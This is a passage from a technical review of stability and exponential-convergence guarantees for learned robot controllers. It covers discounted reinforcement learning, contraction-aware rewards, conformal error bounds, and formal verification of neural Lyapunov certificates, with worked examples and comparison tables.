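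The policy trained on the machine followed a 300-newton force at 2 Hz with a root-mean-square error of 11.3 newtons, compared with 13.0 for fixed gains. At 0.5 Hz its error was larger than that of fixed gains, at 5.5 newtons compared with 3.3. These results show that learning on the machine was feasible and sometimes useful, but they don't measure a decay rate.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What it guarantees | Where | Model it relies on |
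|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised violations, as in Sun and colleagues | Rate α with a K set by the metric, if no violations remain | A chosen region, after a check between samples | Equations of motion, which may include learned parts |
| Stable structure, as in Furieri | A local rate for every setting of the weights | An unknown neighbourhood of the target | Exact f and B, built into the controller |
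| Run-time correction, as in the hydraulic study | Decrease at each step where the correction succeeds; a full exponential guarantee would need every direction | States the system visits | A learned model and a learned metric |

Penalties suit an engineer who needs a stated rate over a known region, because α, K and the region are all explicit. However, training can end with violations, and only a separate proof can rule them out. A stable structure is useful during training because an update can't destabilise the target, but it doesn't establish whether a drone two metres from the target will return. Run-time correction can protect a policy that is still changing, as long as the certificate is valid and the actuators can deliver the correction.

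Model error affects each route differently. The penalty route has the error margin α/K derived earlier if its condition holds throughout the region. In Furieri's controller, model error feeds into the gap between x and x̂, which then may not fade on its own. The target remains exponentially stable if the errors are small enough and vanish at the target, but Furieri leaves explicit robustness bounds to future work. The hydraulic filter uses fresh measurements at every step, which helps with disturbances already visible in the state. However, it calculates the effect of its correction from the learned model, so model error can make the correction too small.

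## Discounted rewards and the two kinds of stability

The penalties in the previous section apply to a controller at one instant at a time. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the total reward along a policy's path, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and ten actions per second, an error one second ahead counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and an error ten seconds ahead counts 37% as much. Stability concerns the distant future, where these weights are smallest, so a policy that maximizes discounted reward can be unstable.

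### How discounting can undo stability

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x⁺ = 2x + u, whose state doubles at every step without control. Each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises the system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.2 the optimal policy is u = −0.62x, under which the state still grows by 38% per step. The cost nearly doubles at each step, but its weight falls to a fifth, so the total discounted cost stays finite. A stronger correction would increase the immediate cost by more than it would reduce the discounted future cost.

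In general, a finite discounted quadratic cost ensures only that the state grows by less than a factor of 1/√γ per step. *Discounted LQR* explains that this is because the optimal cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function for the closed loop with its dynamics scaled by √γ, but not necessarily for the real loop. The limit on growth per step is a factor of 2.24 at γ = 0.2 and 1.005 at γ = 0.99.

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) derives the same effect in continuous time. If the weight of future costs decays as e^(−t/τ), the optimal feedback for a linear system is the same as the undiscounted optimal feedback for a system whose modes all decay faster by 1/(2τ). With this feedback, the real system decays more slowly than the hypothetical one by 1/(2τ). At ten steps per second, that is 0.05 per second for γ = 0.99 and 11.5 per second for γ = 0.1.

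Lowering γ can restore stability. *Discounted LQR* gives an example in which the system is stable without any control. Under the optimal policy, the closed loop is stable for γ below 0.02, where the policy applies almost no control, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12.

The optimal cost-to-go V, which reinforcement learning researchers call the value function, is also a less reliable certificate under discounting. If C(s) is the cost of the current step and s′ is the next state, then

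V(s) = C(s) + γV(s′)

Rearranging shows that V falls exactly when C(s) > (1 − γ)V(s), where the right-hand side is a weighted average of the current cost and all later ones. In the example from *Discounted LQR*, V falls at every state only for γ of at least 0.97, although the closed loop is stable for every γ above 0.12. Long and colleagues narrow this kind of gap by adding a term to V and letting the sum rise temporarily, provided that a weighted average of its values over the next few steps is below its current value. For x⁺ = 2x + u, a one-step decrease proves stability for γ above 0.81, and a two-step average proves it for γ above 0.62. With more steps, the proven threshold approaches the true one of 1/3.

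The state where the optimal loop settles also generally depends on the discount factor γ, as *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) shows. Suppose the system x⁺ = 0.5x + u should stay near x = 1, with stage cost (x − 1)² + u². Holding the state at 1 requires constant control effort, so the optimal loop settles lower, at 0.8 without discounting and at 0.57 with γ = 0.5.

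*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property for systems with random disturbances. Under the paper's conditions, the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target, and a γ closer to 1 allows a smaller neighbourhood.

### How CARL trains a policy

Contraction-aware reinforcement learning (CARL), the method of Cho and colleagues, uses a reward that measures the error in a learned contraction metric and does not penalize actions.

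Training starts with two networks that learn f and B in the model ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u from recorded states, inputs and velocities. A third network, the metric generator, maps each state to a mean and a variance for the metric M(x). It trains on the C3M loss described in the previous section, evaluated with the learned model. A bonus for variance, larger when the policy's reward is low, keeps the metric from converging too early.

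Let E = (x − xᵣ)ᵀM(x)(x − xᵣ) be the squared error in the metric. The reward is

R = 1/(1 + E)

plus a small bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. R equals 1 on the reference and falls towards 0 far from it. The theory measures E along the shortest curve in the metric, which is costly to compute, so training uses the straight-line difference.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the policy in a simulator, using the rewards to update it in small steps. The generator is updated once after every several policy updates, so that the policy can adapt to the new reward. The simulator supplies the next state, so the learned model affects the policy only through the metric. Cho and colleagues also tried rewarding the contraction condition directly, but this made training unstable.

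The hovering drone shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose it acts ten times a second with no limit on its acceleration. The table gives the optimal policy's decay rate near the mark for two choices of E, where e is the position error and v is the velocity.

| Squared error E in the reward | Decay rate, γ close to 0 | Decay rate, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| e² + v² | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2e² + 2ev + v² | 1.05 | 1.40 |

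The first measure counts the speed the drone needs to return to the mark as an error, and the benefit of returning comes only later, so under heavy discounting the optimal controller barely moves the drone. The second measure, the Lyapunov function from the first section, falls as soon as the drone starts moving towards the mark, so a contraction metric can make up for a short horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is long enough for either measure to work.

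### Two theorems and a threshold

Both of CARL's theorems assume that there is a contracting policy, which multiplies E by at most e^(−2αΔt) in each step of length Δt. They concern the bounded cost C = 1 − R = E/(1 + E), without the bonus for randomness. Maximising the discounted reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of C.

Under the contracting policy C also shrinks, but more slowly, because it levels off at 1 for large errors. Write ρ = e^(−2α̃Δt) for the factor by which it shrinks per step, where α̃ is smaller than α. The contracting policy's discounted cost is at most C(1 + γρ + γ²ρ² + …), and the optimal policy can't cost more, so

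V(s) ≤ C(s)/(1 − γρ)

Since ρ is below 1, the right-hand side is less than C(s)/(1 − γ), which is the condition for V to fall. V therefore falls at every step and converges to a limit L, so C converges to (1 − γ)L. Substituting both limits into the bound gives L ≤ L(1 − γ)/(1 − γρ), which is possible only if L = 0. This proves the first theorem, that the optimal policy is incrementally asymptotically stable for every γ between 0 and 1.

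The second theorem gives incremental exponential stability, but only for

γ < e^(2α̃Δt) − 1

With the target rate α = 0.5 and the wheeled robot's ten actions per second, the threshold is at most e^0.1 − 1 ≈ 0.105. The other two robots acted twenty times a second, which lowers this bound to about 0.051. Cho and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which is above both bounds, so their exponential stability theorem does not cover their experiments.

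The actual threshold is even lower because α̃ depends on the size of the errors. For errors with E up to Ē, ρ is (e^(2αΔt) − 1)/(1 + Ē). For Ē = 10, an error of one metre in a direction where the metric has its largest intended eigenvalue, the threshold falls below 0.01. Training with that discount factor would weight the error two steps ahead less than a ten-thousandth as much as the current error.

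### An exponential bound for every discount factor

The threshold comes from the proof method, which requires C to shrink at every step. This is stronger than exponential stability, which allows C to overshoot before it decays. The proof shows that each step multiplies C by at most ρ/(1 − γρ), which is below 1 only under the threshold. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.905, this bound is 8.7, so C might grow at first.

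The ingredients of the first theorem already give a rate for any γ. The bound on V means that C(s) ≥ (1 − γρ)V(s). Substituting this into γV(s′) = V(s) − C(s) gives γV(s′) ≤ γρV(s), and therefore

V(s′) ≤ ρV(s)

V shrinks by the factor ρ at every step, whatever the discount factor. Since C never exceeds V, after k steps

C(sₖ) ≤ V(sₖ) ≤ ρᵏV(s₀) ≤ ρᵏ · C(s₀)/(1 − γρ)

The bounded cost decays exponentially at the rate of the contracting policy, with an overshoot factor of 1/(1 − γρ). The discount factor γ affects only the overshoot factor, which stays below 1/(1 − ρ) even as γ approaches 1.

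To turn this into a bound on the state error, suppose that E stays below Ē along the path. Then C ≤ E ≤ (1 + Ē)C, so

E(sₖ) ≤ ρᵏ · E(s₀)(1 + Ē)/(1 − γρ)

Taking square roots gives a bound with rate α̃ on distance in the metric. The table shows the bound's constants for α = 0.5, ten steps per second and γ = 0.99.

| Largest squared error Ē | Threshold for γ in the theorem | Rate α̃ | Overshoot of the distance in the metric |
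|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.26 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.0096 | 0.048 | 24 |

Measured in ordinary distance, the overshoot can be up to ten times larger for the intended range of eigenvalues. The rate recovers as the error shrinks, because ρ approaches e^(−2αΔt) near the reference. The assumption on Ē holds automatically for starts close enough to the reference, because if C(s₀)/(1 − γρ) is below 1, C can never exceed that value, which bounds E.

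This argument requires that actions have no cost. With the cost x² + u², the contracting policy's actions add to its total cost, and the bound on V may not be small enough. This is why x⁺ = 2x + u can be unstable for small γ without contradicting the theorem. If its cost were x² alone, the optimal policy would be u = −2x for every γ above 0.

### From the optimum to a trained network

The two theorems and the exponential bound all apply to a policy exactly optimal from every state, under one fixed metric. PPO returns an only approximately optimal network, and it trains with a bonus for random actions, under a metric that keeps changing and may not satisfy the conditions required of it.

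A network's discounted cost V would still shrink by a fixed factor per step if V(s) ≤ κC(s) at every state, with κ below 1/(1 − γ). This follows from V(s) = C(s) + γV(s′), which holds for any deterministic policy. At γ = 0.99 the limit on κ is 100, well above the 9.6 that the contracting policy guarantees for small errors. But the condition must hold arbitrarily close to the reference, and a network that settles a centimetre away fails it there. On the reference itself, C is zero but V is positive because the network will drift off.

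If a near-optimal network's discounted cost exceeds the optimum by at most η from every state, then for small errors and the same constants, V eventually stays at or below about 1.1η. This guarantees an error ball rather than convergence. Average rewards from training can't establish the cost bound, because it has to hold from every state.

### Results in simulation

Cho and colleagues compared CARL with four other methods on four simulated systems: a car, a planar aircraft that takes off vertically, a landing drone and a ten-dimensional quadrotor. They trained each learned controller with five random seeds and tested it on 10 references from 10 starting states each. One of the four methods was PPO with the same reward as CARL but with M fixed at the identity matrix, so comparing it with CARL isolates the effect of the metric.

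Their measure, the modified area under the curve (mAUC), sums the normalised error (the distance from the reference divided by its starting value) over the run. It multiplies the sum by L_max/L, where L is the number of steps before the run ended and L_max the number in a full run, so a controller gains nothing by failing early. The printed formula is a plain sum whose first term is 1, so the car's score of 1.07 makes sense only if each term is also multiplied by the time step, which makes the measure an area in seconds. If the error stays below K·e^(−αt) throughout a full run, the measure is at most K/α, the ratio that also sets the radius of the error ball. A low score could come from a small K or a large α.

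The table shows mean mAUC, where lower is better. In the rows marked "sparse data", the model learned from 10,000 samples near reference paths instead of 100,000 spread over the state space.

| Method | Car | Planar aircraft | Landing drone | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | 1.07 | 7.49 | 2.47 | 5.55 |
| C3M | 1.06 | 29.6 | 2.63 | 6.97 |
| PPO | 1.56 | 12.7 | 2.64 | 5.84 |
| LQR | 9.6 | 17.7 | 5.7 | 5.79 |
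| CARL, sparse data | 1.47 | 7.87 | 2.53 | 5.75 |
| C3M, sparse data | 10.8 | 33.2 | 3.88 | 5.96 |
| LQR, sparse data | 16.1 | 32.5 | 9.49 | 6.34 |

CARL's clearest gain was on the planar aircraft, where its score was 41% below that of PPO, the next best method. On the landing drone and the quadrotor, the 95% confidence intervals of CARL, C3M and PPO overlap. The randomness in the metric generator made little difference. With a single metric per state, the score rose from 7.49 to 8.79 on the planar aircraft and by less than 0.1 on the other systems.

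Sparse data hurt C3M far more than CARL. On the car, C3M's score rose tenfold to 10.8 (lower is better), while CARL's rose to 1.47. C3M computes its policy's training signal from the learned model, so model errors distort the policy directly. CARL trains its policy on the simulator's true dynamics, so model errors affect it only through the metric. The comparison therefore reflects CARL's access to an accurate simulator as well as its method. PPO, which had the same access but no model, scored 1.56 on the car, close to CARL's 1.47, so most of the metric's benefit there disappeared when the model was poor. The benefit remained on the planar aircraft.

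The ranking of the competing methods also depends on details of the set-up. In an earlier version of the study, LQR scored best on the car, with 1.5 against 1.7 for the contraction-guided method. On the quadrotor, PPO scored 14 in that version and 5.84 in the later one.

### Three robots

Cho and colleagues then trained policies for a wheeled robot, a drone with flapping wings and a six-legged robot with 18 joints. For each robot they recorded 26 paths, using 20 to fit a model, five to select a policy and one as the test reference. They trained the policies in a simulator built from the model, then ran each policy on the robot from five starting positions. They used no special techniques to account for differences between the simulator and the robot.

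CARL followed the test reference best on all three robots. On the wheeled robot, C3M failed to follow the path and PPO jittered. On the flapping drone, every method had large errors, but C3M and PPO left the safety zone early, which ended their flights. The drone was too unstable for direct control, so its on-board position controller carried out the policy's commands. On the six-legged robot, C3M diverged in several runs, and PPO moved more smoothly than CARL but strayed further from the path. CARL took 8% longer to train than C3M and 18% longer than PPO.

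These tests are small, with one reference and five starts per robot. Cho and colleagues leave a comparison with well-tuned conventional controllers to future work.

The theorems' assumptions also fail for the fitted models of the wheeled and six-legged robots. These models have f = 0, so, as with the car whose speed and turning rate are both inputs, no metric can meet the generator's conditions for any α above 0. C3M relies on these conditions directly, which may be why it failed on the wheeled robot. CARL's success on that robot is evidence that the reward is useful in practice, but it doesn't test the theorems, because they assume the conditions are met.

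### A statistical bound under model error

Calculating the error ball K·d̄/α requires a bound d̄ on the model error, which nobody knows for a real robot. Conformal prediction replaces d̄ with a bound that holds with a chosen probability. An engineer makes N calibration runs and records the largest model error in each. For a failure probability ε, let Q be the ⌈(1 − ε)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of these N errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. The largest error in a new run is then at most Q with probability at least 1 − ε.

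The argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so their distribution doesn't matter. If the new run is exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any position among the N + 1 values. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) note in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* that a useful bound needs at least (1 − ε)/ε runs, which is 19 for 95%. With 19 runs, Q is the largest error observed.

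The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 runs, a given set has a one-in-ten chance of true coverage below 89%. With several hundred runs, the coverage is usually within a percentage point or two of 95%.

Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto (2025) replace d̄ with Q in *Conformal Contraction for Robust Nonlinear Control with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. With probability at least 1 − ε, the earlier exponential bound then holds throughout a run of fixed length, with an error ball of radius K·Q/α. Their controller predicts the model error and cancels the part that the actuators can reach, so Q only has to cover the rest. They calibrated on 540 simulated runs of a three-dimensional system with wrong parameters and weakened actuators, and 96.7% of 245 test runs stayed inside a tube designed for 95% coverage. In a second test, with a planar aircraft, all ten runs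 stayed inside the tube, but this would happen about one time in nine even if the tube had only 80% coverage.

Hsu and Tsukamoto aim for convergence to the target itself by requiring a Lyapunov function to fall fast enough even under the worst error of size Q. Their theorem assumes continuous policies, which can't meet this requirement arbitrarily close to the target. For ẋ = u + d with V = x², the condition requires u ≤ −Q just above zero and u ≥ Q just below it. A continuous policy can meet the condition only outside some ball around the target, so the state may remain inside that ball without converging to the target.

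Cho and colleagues build their robustness theorem for CARL on the same idea. They start with the conformal error bound for the contracting policy, then assume that the optimal policy has a lower cumulative tracking error. Optimality doesn't imply this, because the optimal policy minimises a discounted and bounded cost. Their final inequality is also very weak. Its left-hand side is the square root of the squared errors summed over κ steps, divided by κ, as κ goes to infinity. For a constant squared error E this is √(E/κ), which tends to zero, so a robot that stayed a metre from its path forever would satisfy the inequality. The bound for the contracting policy is the informative result, and it gives an error ball of radius 20·Q for the intended metric and rate.

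Exchangeability is also easy to lose. A new policy visits new states, where the model may be worse, so calibration runs from an old policy are no longer valid for it. Even using the tube to plan safer references changes which states the system visits, and Wei and colleagues suggest splitting the calibration data in two to deal with this. For policies that keep learning, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) computes how far one update can shift the closed loop's behaviour and widens the error bound to match, so that a guarantee from one round of training carries over to the next.

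## Proving the guarantee over a region of states

While a conformal bound covers a new run with a chosen probability, a Lyapunov or contraction proof has to cover every state in a region, including states that no run has visited. Low training loss is not enough for such a proof, because a neural network may behave quite differently between the sampled states than at them.

Suppose the closed loop is ẋ = −x + b(x) for x between −1 and 1, where b is a triangular bump of height 1 and width 0.001, centred at 0.5. A network can produce this bump with three ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With V = x², V̇ is negative everywhere except at zero and in a stretch about 0.0005 wide near 0.5. A thousand uniformly random samples have a 78% chance of all missing that stretch, in which case the training loss is zero. Yet a system that starts at 1 settles at about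 0.5 instead of reaching the target at zero.

Samples can prove that the checked expression is negative across a region if the researcher can bound its slope. If the expression changes by at most L per unit of distance, a value below −Lh at a sample guarantees a negative value everywhere within h of it. But a grid with a spacing of 0.01 over a range of 2 in each variable needs 200 points for one state variable and about 10²³ for ten.

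Simulated runs leave a similar gap. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy and a Lyapunov function for a simulated quadrotor with 12 states. They started over a million runs inside the claimed region, and all of them converged. If the starts were independent, fewer than about three in a million starts in the region would fail, with 95% confidence. But a longer gradient search often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so the runs could not replace a proof.

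### Searching for a counterexample

One way to prove a condition is to use a solver that never misses a violation, like the one in neural Lyapunov control. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the solver dReal, which relies on interval arithmetic. dReal replaces each state variable by a range and computes a range certain to contain the result. If the range of V̇ over a box of states is entirely below zero, the condition holds throughout the box and the solver discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box into smaller ones and repeats the calculation. When a box becomes narrower than a tolerance, 10⁻⁴ in the paper's examples, the solver stops and returns that box as a possible counterexample.

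Interval arithmetic treats terms that share a variable as if they were independent. For x between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0. Splitting the region into smaller boxes tightens the ranges, but the solver may need a huge number of boxes.

Mixed-integer programming instead searches for the worst violation. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so a network can be encoded exactly with one binary variable per unit. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) divides the region into cells and maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) in each, where x⁺ is the next state. A negative maximum proves that V decreases throughout the cell. The method replaces the nonlinear dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds, which can only raise the computed maximum. The proof therefore remains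 valid, but the method may fail to verify a controller for which V does decrease.

### Writing the decrease as a sum of squares

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for such a sum and for the Lyapunov function V at the same time. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) applies this to neural network policies. For a given z, the output y = max(0, z) of a ReLU unit is the only y that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0, so these polynomial conditions describe the network exactly.

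Suppose x⁺ = x + u with the policy u = −0.5x − 0.25y, where y = max(0, x). Then x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.25y, and the identity y² = xy gives (x⁺)² = 0.25x² − 0.1875y². For V = c·x²,

V(x) − V(x⁺) − x² = (0.75c − 1)x² + 0.1875c·y²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares whenever c is at least 4/3, so V falls by at least x² per step from any starting state. This proves global asymptotic stability.

A proof over a limited region needs a function V that decreases at every step and has a level set that contains the target and lies inside the region. Detailleur and colleagues give the example of the unstable system x⁺ = 2x with V = (x² − 4)²/5. For |x| ≤ 0.5, V falls by at least x² at every step, which satisfies the local decrease condition, but only because V peaks at the target and the state is moving away from it. No level set of this V both contains the target and stays inside the region, because V is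 3.2 at the target and only 2.8 at the region's edge.

The method requires polynomial dynamics and activation functions that polynomials can describe. For tanh, Detailleur and colleagues substitute a similar curve, 1.171x/√(1 + (1.171x)²), which polynomials can describe exactly. An existing tanh network needs an approximate description. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification…* that an approximate description allows several outputs for the same input, so V has to decrease for all of them, including outputs that the network never produces.

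### Bounding the network and splitting the region

The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces each nonlinear step with straight lines above and below it. It combines these lines into one linear lower bound for the whole expression, whose minimum over a box of states is easy to compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for control problems. A gradient search first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, the verifier computes the bound for the whole region, then splits any box where the bound is inconclusive.

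A closed loop with two ReLU units shows the steps:

x⁺ = 0.2x + 1.5r₁ − 1.5r₂, with r₁ = max(0, x − 0.4) and r₂ = max(0, x − 0.6)

Let V = |x| and suppose we want V to fall by at least 10% per step for x between 0 and 1. Since x⁺ is never negative there, the condition is

F(x) = 0.9x − x⁺ = 0.7x − 1.5r₁ + 1.5r₂ ≥ 0

Because F contains −1.5r₁, bounding F from below requires a line above r₁. The line from r₁ = 0 at x = 0 to r₁ = 0.6 at x = 1 gives r₁ ≤ 0.6x. The bound also requires a line below r₂, and r₂ ≥ s(x − 0.6) is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1. With s = 0, F ≥ 0.7x − 0.9x = −0.2x, which reaches −0.2 at x = 1. The best s raises the minimum only to −0.12. This is still negative, so the bound is inconclusive and the verifier splits the interval at 0.5.

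For x between 0 and 0.5, r₂ is zero and the upper line for r₁ tightens to 0.2x, so F ≥ 0.7x − 0.3x = 0.4x ≥ 0. For x between 0.5 and 1, r₁ equals x − 0.4 exactly. With s = 0, the lower bound on F is 0.6 − 0.8x, which still falls to −0.2, but with s = 1 it is 0.7x − 0.3, which is at least 0.05. The verifier adjusts slopes like s automatically to find the tightest bound. F is therefore nonnegative on both halves, so V falls by at least 10% per step. For negative x, both units output zero and x⁺ = 0.2x, so the guarantee holds for every start between −1 and 1, with K = 1. Interval arithmetic would have needed pieces narrower than 0.08 around x = 0.6.

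With more than one state variable, the intervals become boxes, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once. The verifier usually splits a box along the direction in which the linear bound varies most. In continuous time it also has to bound the gradient of V, by including the derivative calculation in the expression it bounds. The products in V̇ loosen the linear bounds, which makes continuous-time proofs much harder.

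### From a proved decrease to a time constant

V has to decrease along whole paths, and a path may leave the box that the verifier checked. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore checks a combined condition at every state x in the box. Either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state is in the box and

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for a fixed κ between 0 and 1. A path that starts in the box with V < ρ then stays there, and V shrinks by the factor 1 − κ at each step.

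The tutorial concludes only that these states belong to the region of attraction. If V also lies between k₁‖x‖² and k₂‖x‖², the same check proves exponential stability on that set, with K = √(k₂/k₁) and

α = −ln(1 − κ)/(2Δt)

where Δt is the time step. The time constant 1/α is the time in which the error bound falls to 37% of its value. The tutorial's code example uses κ = 0.1, which gives a time constant of 19 steps, but states no time step. The table converts κ into seconds.

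| κ per step | Δt = 0.01 s | Δt = 0.05 s | Δt = 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 s | 0.95 s | 1.9 s |
| 0.01 | 2 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| 0.001 | 20 s | 100 s | 200 s |

Many studies check only that V(x⁺) < V(x). If this holds everywhere except at the target, and V and the closed loop are continuous, it proves asymptotic stability and a region of attraction, but not how fast the state converges. A numerical margin would bound the speed in part of the region. If V falls by at least m per step wherever it exceeds some small value, then within the level set V ≤ c, each step multiplies V by at most 1 − m/c until V reaches that value. With m = 0.001, c = 10 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the resulting bound on the state has a time constant of 1,000 seconds if V is quadratic.

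Ledesma Martin and Pauli come close to an exponential guarantee without claiming one. In their most successful design, V lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, where the designer sets μ = 0.5 and ν = 2. This gives K = ν/μ = 4 whatever the network's weights. With their time step of 0.05 seconds, checking that V falls by at least 10% at each step, instead of only that it falls, would have certified a time constant of 0.95 seconds. A smaller K may also enlarge the certified region. In a test with one random seed per setting, lowering ν to 1, which lowers K to 2, produced the largest region for both of their systems.

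The sum-of-squares condition is stronger than strict decrease because V falls by at least ‖x‖² per step. If V, shifted so that its minimum is zero, satisfies V(x) ≤ k₂‖x‖², then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − 1/k₂)V(x), which again proves exponential stability. This quadratic upper bound holds on any bounded region if V is a polynomial in the state. It can fail if V contains the output of a ReLU unit that switches on exactly at the target, since V may then grow in proportion to the distance from the target. Detailleur and colleagues prove only asymptotic stability, which holds in both cases. In the earlier example with c = 4/3, the proof gives V(x⁺) ≤ V(x)/4, so the error at least halves at every step.

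For continuous time, the 2025 study by Li and colleagues proves that V̇ < 0 wherever V lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. It also checks that paths cannot leave through the sides of the box. Every path that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, but the proof gives no bound on that time. The 2026 tutorial restates this theorem with V̇ ≤ −κV, where κ is now a rate per second, which bounds the time by ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. With c₂ = 100c₁ and κ = 0.1 per second, the bound is 46 seconds. The verification times in the 2025 study are for the weaker condition, V̇ < 0.

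### Near the equilibrium

At the target V and V̇ are both zero, so no verifier can prove V̇ < 0 on a box that contains it. Boxes close to the target are also difficult. For the hovering drone, V̇ = −4e² − 4ev − 2v². On the box where e lies between h and 2h and v lies between −2h and −h, the true V̇ is at most −2h², but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of +10h². Halving h divides both numbers by four, so V̇ < 0 is no easier to prove at the smaller scale. Each halving of the distance to the target therefore needs as many boxes as the last, and covering every state up to the target would take infinitely many.

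In the tutorial's code, the verifier accepts values of V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) up to 10⁻⁶ instead of requiring them to be negative. V then ends at or below 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. If V ≥ ‖x‖², the state ends within 0.0032 of the target, an error ball like those that disturbances cause. The tutorial handles bounded disturbances with the same arithmetic, adding the disturbance to the verifier's inputs. This bound relies on the proportional decrease, because the tutorial's simplified condition, V(x⁺) < V(x) + 10⁻⁶, would let V rise at every step.

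Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, as Chang and colleagues did, so they can prove only convergence to a neighbourhood, and only under further conditions. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues excludes the level set V ≤ c₁, which has the advantage that no path can leave it. Inside that set, the state might still circle the target forever or settle beside it.

Hu and colleagues cover the excluded set with a separate proof that analyses the linearisation. In one example, an electromagnet holds an 84-gram iron ball at a gap of 7 millimetres. The three states are the magnetic flux, the gap and the ball's momentum. They scale each state to lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can vary by 1.5 millimetres either way. They use dReal to prove that V decreases everywhere in this cube outside a ball of radius 0.04 in the scaled states.

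Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues linearise the closed loop. All eigenvalues have real parts of −7.48 or below, so a quadratic function zᵀPz, where z is the scaled state, decreases along the linearised dynamics. It also decreases along the true dynamics wherever the linear part outweighs the curvature, which they bound through second derivatives. Their calculation allows an excluded ball of radius up to 0.0617, so 0.04 is small enough. Every path from the certified level set therefore converges to the target. The convergence is also exponential on that set because the eigenvalues have negative real parts, although they claim only asymptotic stability.

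The local step is not yet a proof, because Hu and colleagues estimate the largest second derivative from dense samples, which can miss the true maximum. The radius they allow is inversely proportional to this value, so the conclusion would still hold if they had underestimated it by up to 54%. They also sample only inside the ball of radius 0.04, although a path can leave that ball before it converges. Bounding the second derivative with interval arithmetic over a larger ball would fix both problems.

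The two parts of the proof also imply different convergence speeds. Near the target, the time constant is 1/7.48 ≈ 0.13 seconds. Farther out, the certificate guarantees only V̇ ≤ −0.01‖z‖², which is −0.000016 per second at the edge of the excluded ball. Under this bound, the state could take up to 36 hours to enter the ball from the highest certified level, V = 2.06. The real system probably takes far less time, but the proof doesn't establish this.

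### Certifying contraction with interval matrices

The contraction condition avoids this difficulty because, as noted earlier, it concerns displacements of a fixed length. Harapanahalli and colleagues certify it for a policy and a metric that they train together. The matrix

S = AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + 2αM

must have no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region, where A contains the slopes of the closed loop and M is the metric. A network produces a matrix Θ(x), and the metric is M = ΘᵀΘ + k₁I, whose eigenvalues cannot fall below k₁.

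Bounding S directly gives loose results because Θ appears in it many times. Harapanahalli and colleagues instead bound the asymmetric matrix

G = k₁(A + αI) + Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(A + αI))

Adding G to its transpose gives S, so the two conditions are equivalent at every state. Interval arithmetic can still give different results for them, as the scalar case shows. Let k₁ = 0 and α = 0.5, with Θ between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and A between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts S between −5.75 and 1.5, so the proof fails. The upper limit uses Θ = 1 in the terms with A and α but Θ = 0.5 in the term with Θ̇, although Θ can have only one value at a time. For G, interval arithmetic first adds Θ̇ to Θ(A + α), which gives a range from −2.5 to 0, and then multiplies by Θ. This puts 2G between −5 and 0, so the proof succeeds.

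For ten states, bound propagation gives a range for each of the 100 entries of G. The worst case lies at a corner where every entry is at one end of its range, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ corners. A theorem published by Jiri Rohn in 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Write G as its centre G_c plus a deviation of at most G_Δ in each entry. For any vector p,

pᵀGp ≤ pᵀG_c p + |p|ᵀG_Δ|p|

where |p| replaces each component by its size. The right-hand side depends on the corner only through the signs of the components of p, and ten components have 1,024 sign patterns. For each pattern s, a computer finds the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of G_c + diag(s)·G_Δ·diag(s). If none is positive, the contraction condition holds throughout the box. Reducing the number of corners loses no accuracy, because each of these matrices lies within the given ranges. Opposite patterns give the same matrix,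 so 512 checks would be enough.

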